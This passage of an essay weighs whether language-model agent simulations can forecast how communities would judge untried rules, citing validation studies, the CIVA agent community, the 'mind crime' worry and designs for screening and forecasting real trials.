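Zhang and colleagues describe several limits of CIVA. Their agents were not playing the part of people, so the results concern communities of AI agents. Telling an agent to hold a value changes its behaviour only temporarily and may change its other values too. Cooperation matters more in CIVA because resources are scarce and there are few institutions, so the results don't predict outcomes in a richer or better-governed society. The exact tipping points depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues also warn against basing policy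 on an artificial community like this one. Researchers could still use CIVA to form a hypothesis about people, such as that a fairly small selfish minority can ruin a poor community, but they would have to test it elsewhere.

### Rules nobody has lived under

Communities most need help with rules that nobody has tried, but simulation is most promising for familiar ones. If another American state considered copying Oregon's assisted dying law, a model could use almost three decades of reports and arguments to predict who would use the law and who would object, but officials there could also read Oregon's reports themselves. For an untried rule, the model would have much less evidence to use.

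Most validation studies don't test models on new scenarios. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which used new scenarios. If a model's training data describes an experiment, the model may repeat the published result. A good match on old experiments is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will do on a new one.

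Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, showed how a model can go wrong when a familiar case changes slightly. Earlier researchers had found that a model's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.95). Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of these scenarios. In one, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and both people and the model GPT-4o mini strongly disapproved. When the last words became "to shave him", people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, but the model's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. Newer models would probably detect this difference, but it is harder to know whether they would detect what is different about a way of life that nobody has described yet.

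If a language model had been trained on everything printed in English and French before 1834, its training data would have included many warnings of revenge and many planters' opinions about free labour, but very little by enslaved people. It would probably have predicted violence in Antigua after emancipation, and it might not have predicted that so many Jamaicans would leave the estates.

Defenders of simulation can reply that new rules are usually made of familiar parts, so we may learn something useful about AI companions from a model trained on many texts about nannies, television and lonely children. This is a fair point, and models' recent success on new survey questions supports it a little. But those questions were about the lives people already had, whereas a moral trial may change what people want.

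### Whose experience would it be?

Even a correct forecast of a society's verdict might seem to lack the experience that made the verdict worth having. When kibbutz parents voted to bring their children home at night, their opinion carried weight because they had lived with the children's houses. A simulated agent that predicts the vote has no such experience. Hullman and colleagues describe evidence that models may not even convey other people's experience well. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers were closer to what outsiders expected members to say than to what members said. In the case of emancipation, this would have meant relying again on planters' views of the people they enslaved.

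This objection is weaker if the forecasts are reliable. If a simulator has correctly predicted what people concluded after living under dozens of new rules, its next forecast is good evidence of what people would conclude from experience, much as a reliable summary of a witness's testimony is evidence even though its author saw nothing. The simulator doesn't need any authority of its own for this, only a good record, which no simulator has yet.

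Participants in a real experiment can also change it as well as judge it, as freed people did by refusing gang labour and buying land. Simulated agents can only do what the designers allow or the model generates. Zhang and colleagues, for example, name giving and attacking among the agents' actions, but not voting to change the rules or moving to another community. Real residents also have no say if a government imposes a rule because simulated residents approved of it.

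If simulated people one day become detailed enough to have experiences, their testimony would be worth much more, but the trial could wrong them. Peng and colleagues mention that language models can simulate harmful situations "without ethical risk", which is true only if the simulation contains nobody who can be harmed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Simulating 100 communities of 100 people 100 times would involve a million simulated lives. If those lives could go badly, testing a cruel rule this way could be worse than trying it in one real town, and the simulated people would have had no chance to refuse.

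Defenders can avoid this problem by claiming only to predict experience, not to produce it. A doctor can predict that an operation will hurt without feeling any pain. But it may be hard to tell whether a very faithful simulation also produces experience. Language models learn from human writing how people describe suffering, so whether an agent complains is weak evidence of whether it suffers.

### Choosing which trials to run

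The more modest proposal is to use simulation to choose and improve real trials. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In the first, researchers validate a model on some cases and then trust it on others. In the second, they simulate first and then test the most promising ideas on people, which can be useful even if the model is often wrong.

Suppose there are 100 possible rules, of which 10 are good, and communities can try only 10. If they choose at random, they can expect to try one good rule. If they first screen the rules with a simulation that passes 70 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones, 7 good rules and 27 bad ones will remain. Choosing 10 at random from those 34, they can expect to try about two good rules instead of one.

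But the simulation has to distinguish good rules from bad ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. If a simulation passed good and bad rules at those rates, its results would not help anyone choose between them.

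A simulation may also reject the best rules because they are unfamiliar. Communities could guard against this by reserving two of their ten trials for rules the simulation rejected. In the example, the expected number of good rules would fall from about 2.1 to 1.7, but the communities would begin to learn how often the simulation was wrong.

Simulation is probably most useful for finding loopholes. Suppose a town plans to pay parents for each school their child attends, and simulated parents enrol the same child in two schools. Even if officials don't trust the simulation, they can see that real parents could do the same and correct the rule before it takes effect. The rule may still have loopholes that the simulated parents don't find. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds published experiments for AI agents, could help researchers learn which human reactions their agents tend to miss.

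Researchers should be more careful about using simulations to decide how large a trial should be. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the effect it is meant to detect. If a simulation exaggerates the effect 4.9 times, as the best-informed agents in the study by Park and colleagues did, the trial will need about 24 times as many people as planned.

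Once a trial is under way, agents can make a small survey more informative. Researchers correct the simulated average by the error they find among real people:

corrected estimate = simulated average for everyone + (real average in the survey − simulated average for the same people)

Suppose a simulation predicts that 70 per cent of residents want to keep a rule. Researchers then survey 500 residents and find that 60 per cent want to keep it, while the simulation predicted 68 per cent for the same 500. The simulation was 8 points too high for this group, so subtracting 8 from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 62 per cent for all residents. If the simulation is good, this estimate will usually be more precise than one from the survey alone, but the method still requires some people to have lived under the rule.

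### Forecasting a verdict before anyone knows it

To show that a simulation predicts moral verdicts, researchers would have to forecast judgments that people have not yet made. They could find communities about to adopt a new rule, interview the residents and build agents from the interviews. They would then publish a forecast of how many residents in each group will want to keep the rule after five years, and why. They would also have to stop changing the model, so that it couldn't learn from news about the trial.

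The forecast would need to beat simpler ones, such as the residents' own predictions or the assumption that nobody's opinion will change. That assumption may be hard to beat, because if opinion moves noticeably in only two communities out of ten, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right about the other eight. Communities where people change their minds are the most informative. If a simulator correctly predicted the direction of change in nine of ten such communities, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since coin flips would do at least as well only about 1 per cent of the time. Ten towns in one country would be less convincing, because opinion in all of them might move together.

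Researchers could get results faster by using historical cases. For example, they could train a model only on texts from before 1985 and ask it to predict how kibbutz members would later vote on communal sleeping. The model would have less text to train on, and researchers who know how the vote went might keep adjusting it until it gave the right answer. They could reduce this risk by adjusting the model on some historical cases and testing it once on others.

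Neither test would justify trusting a simulator with every kind of rule. A simulator that predicts the verdicts residents reach after five years may still fail for rules about AI companions, whose effects take 20 years to appear. Testing those forecasts directly would take as long as the trial itself. Even a perfect forecast of the residents' verdict would reproduce any mistakes in it.
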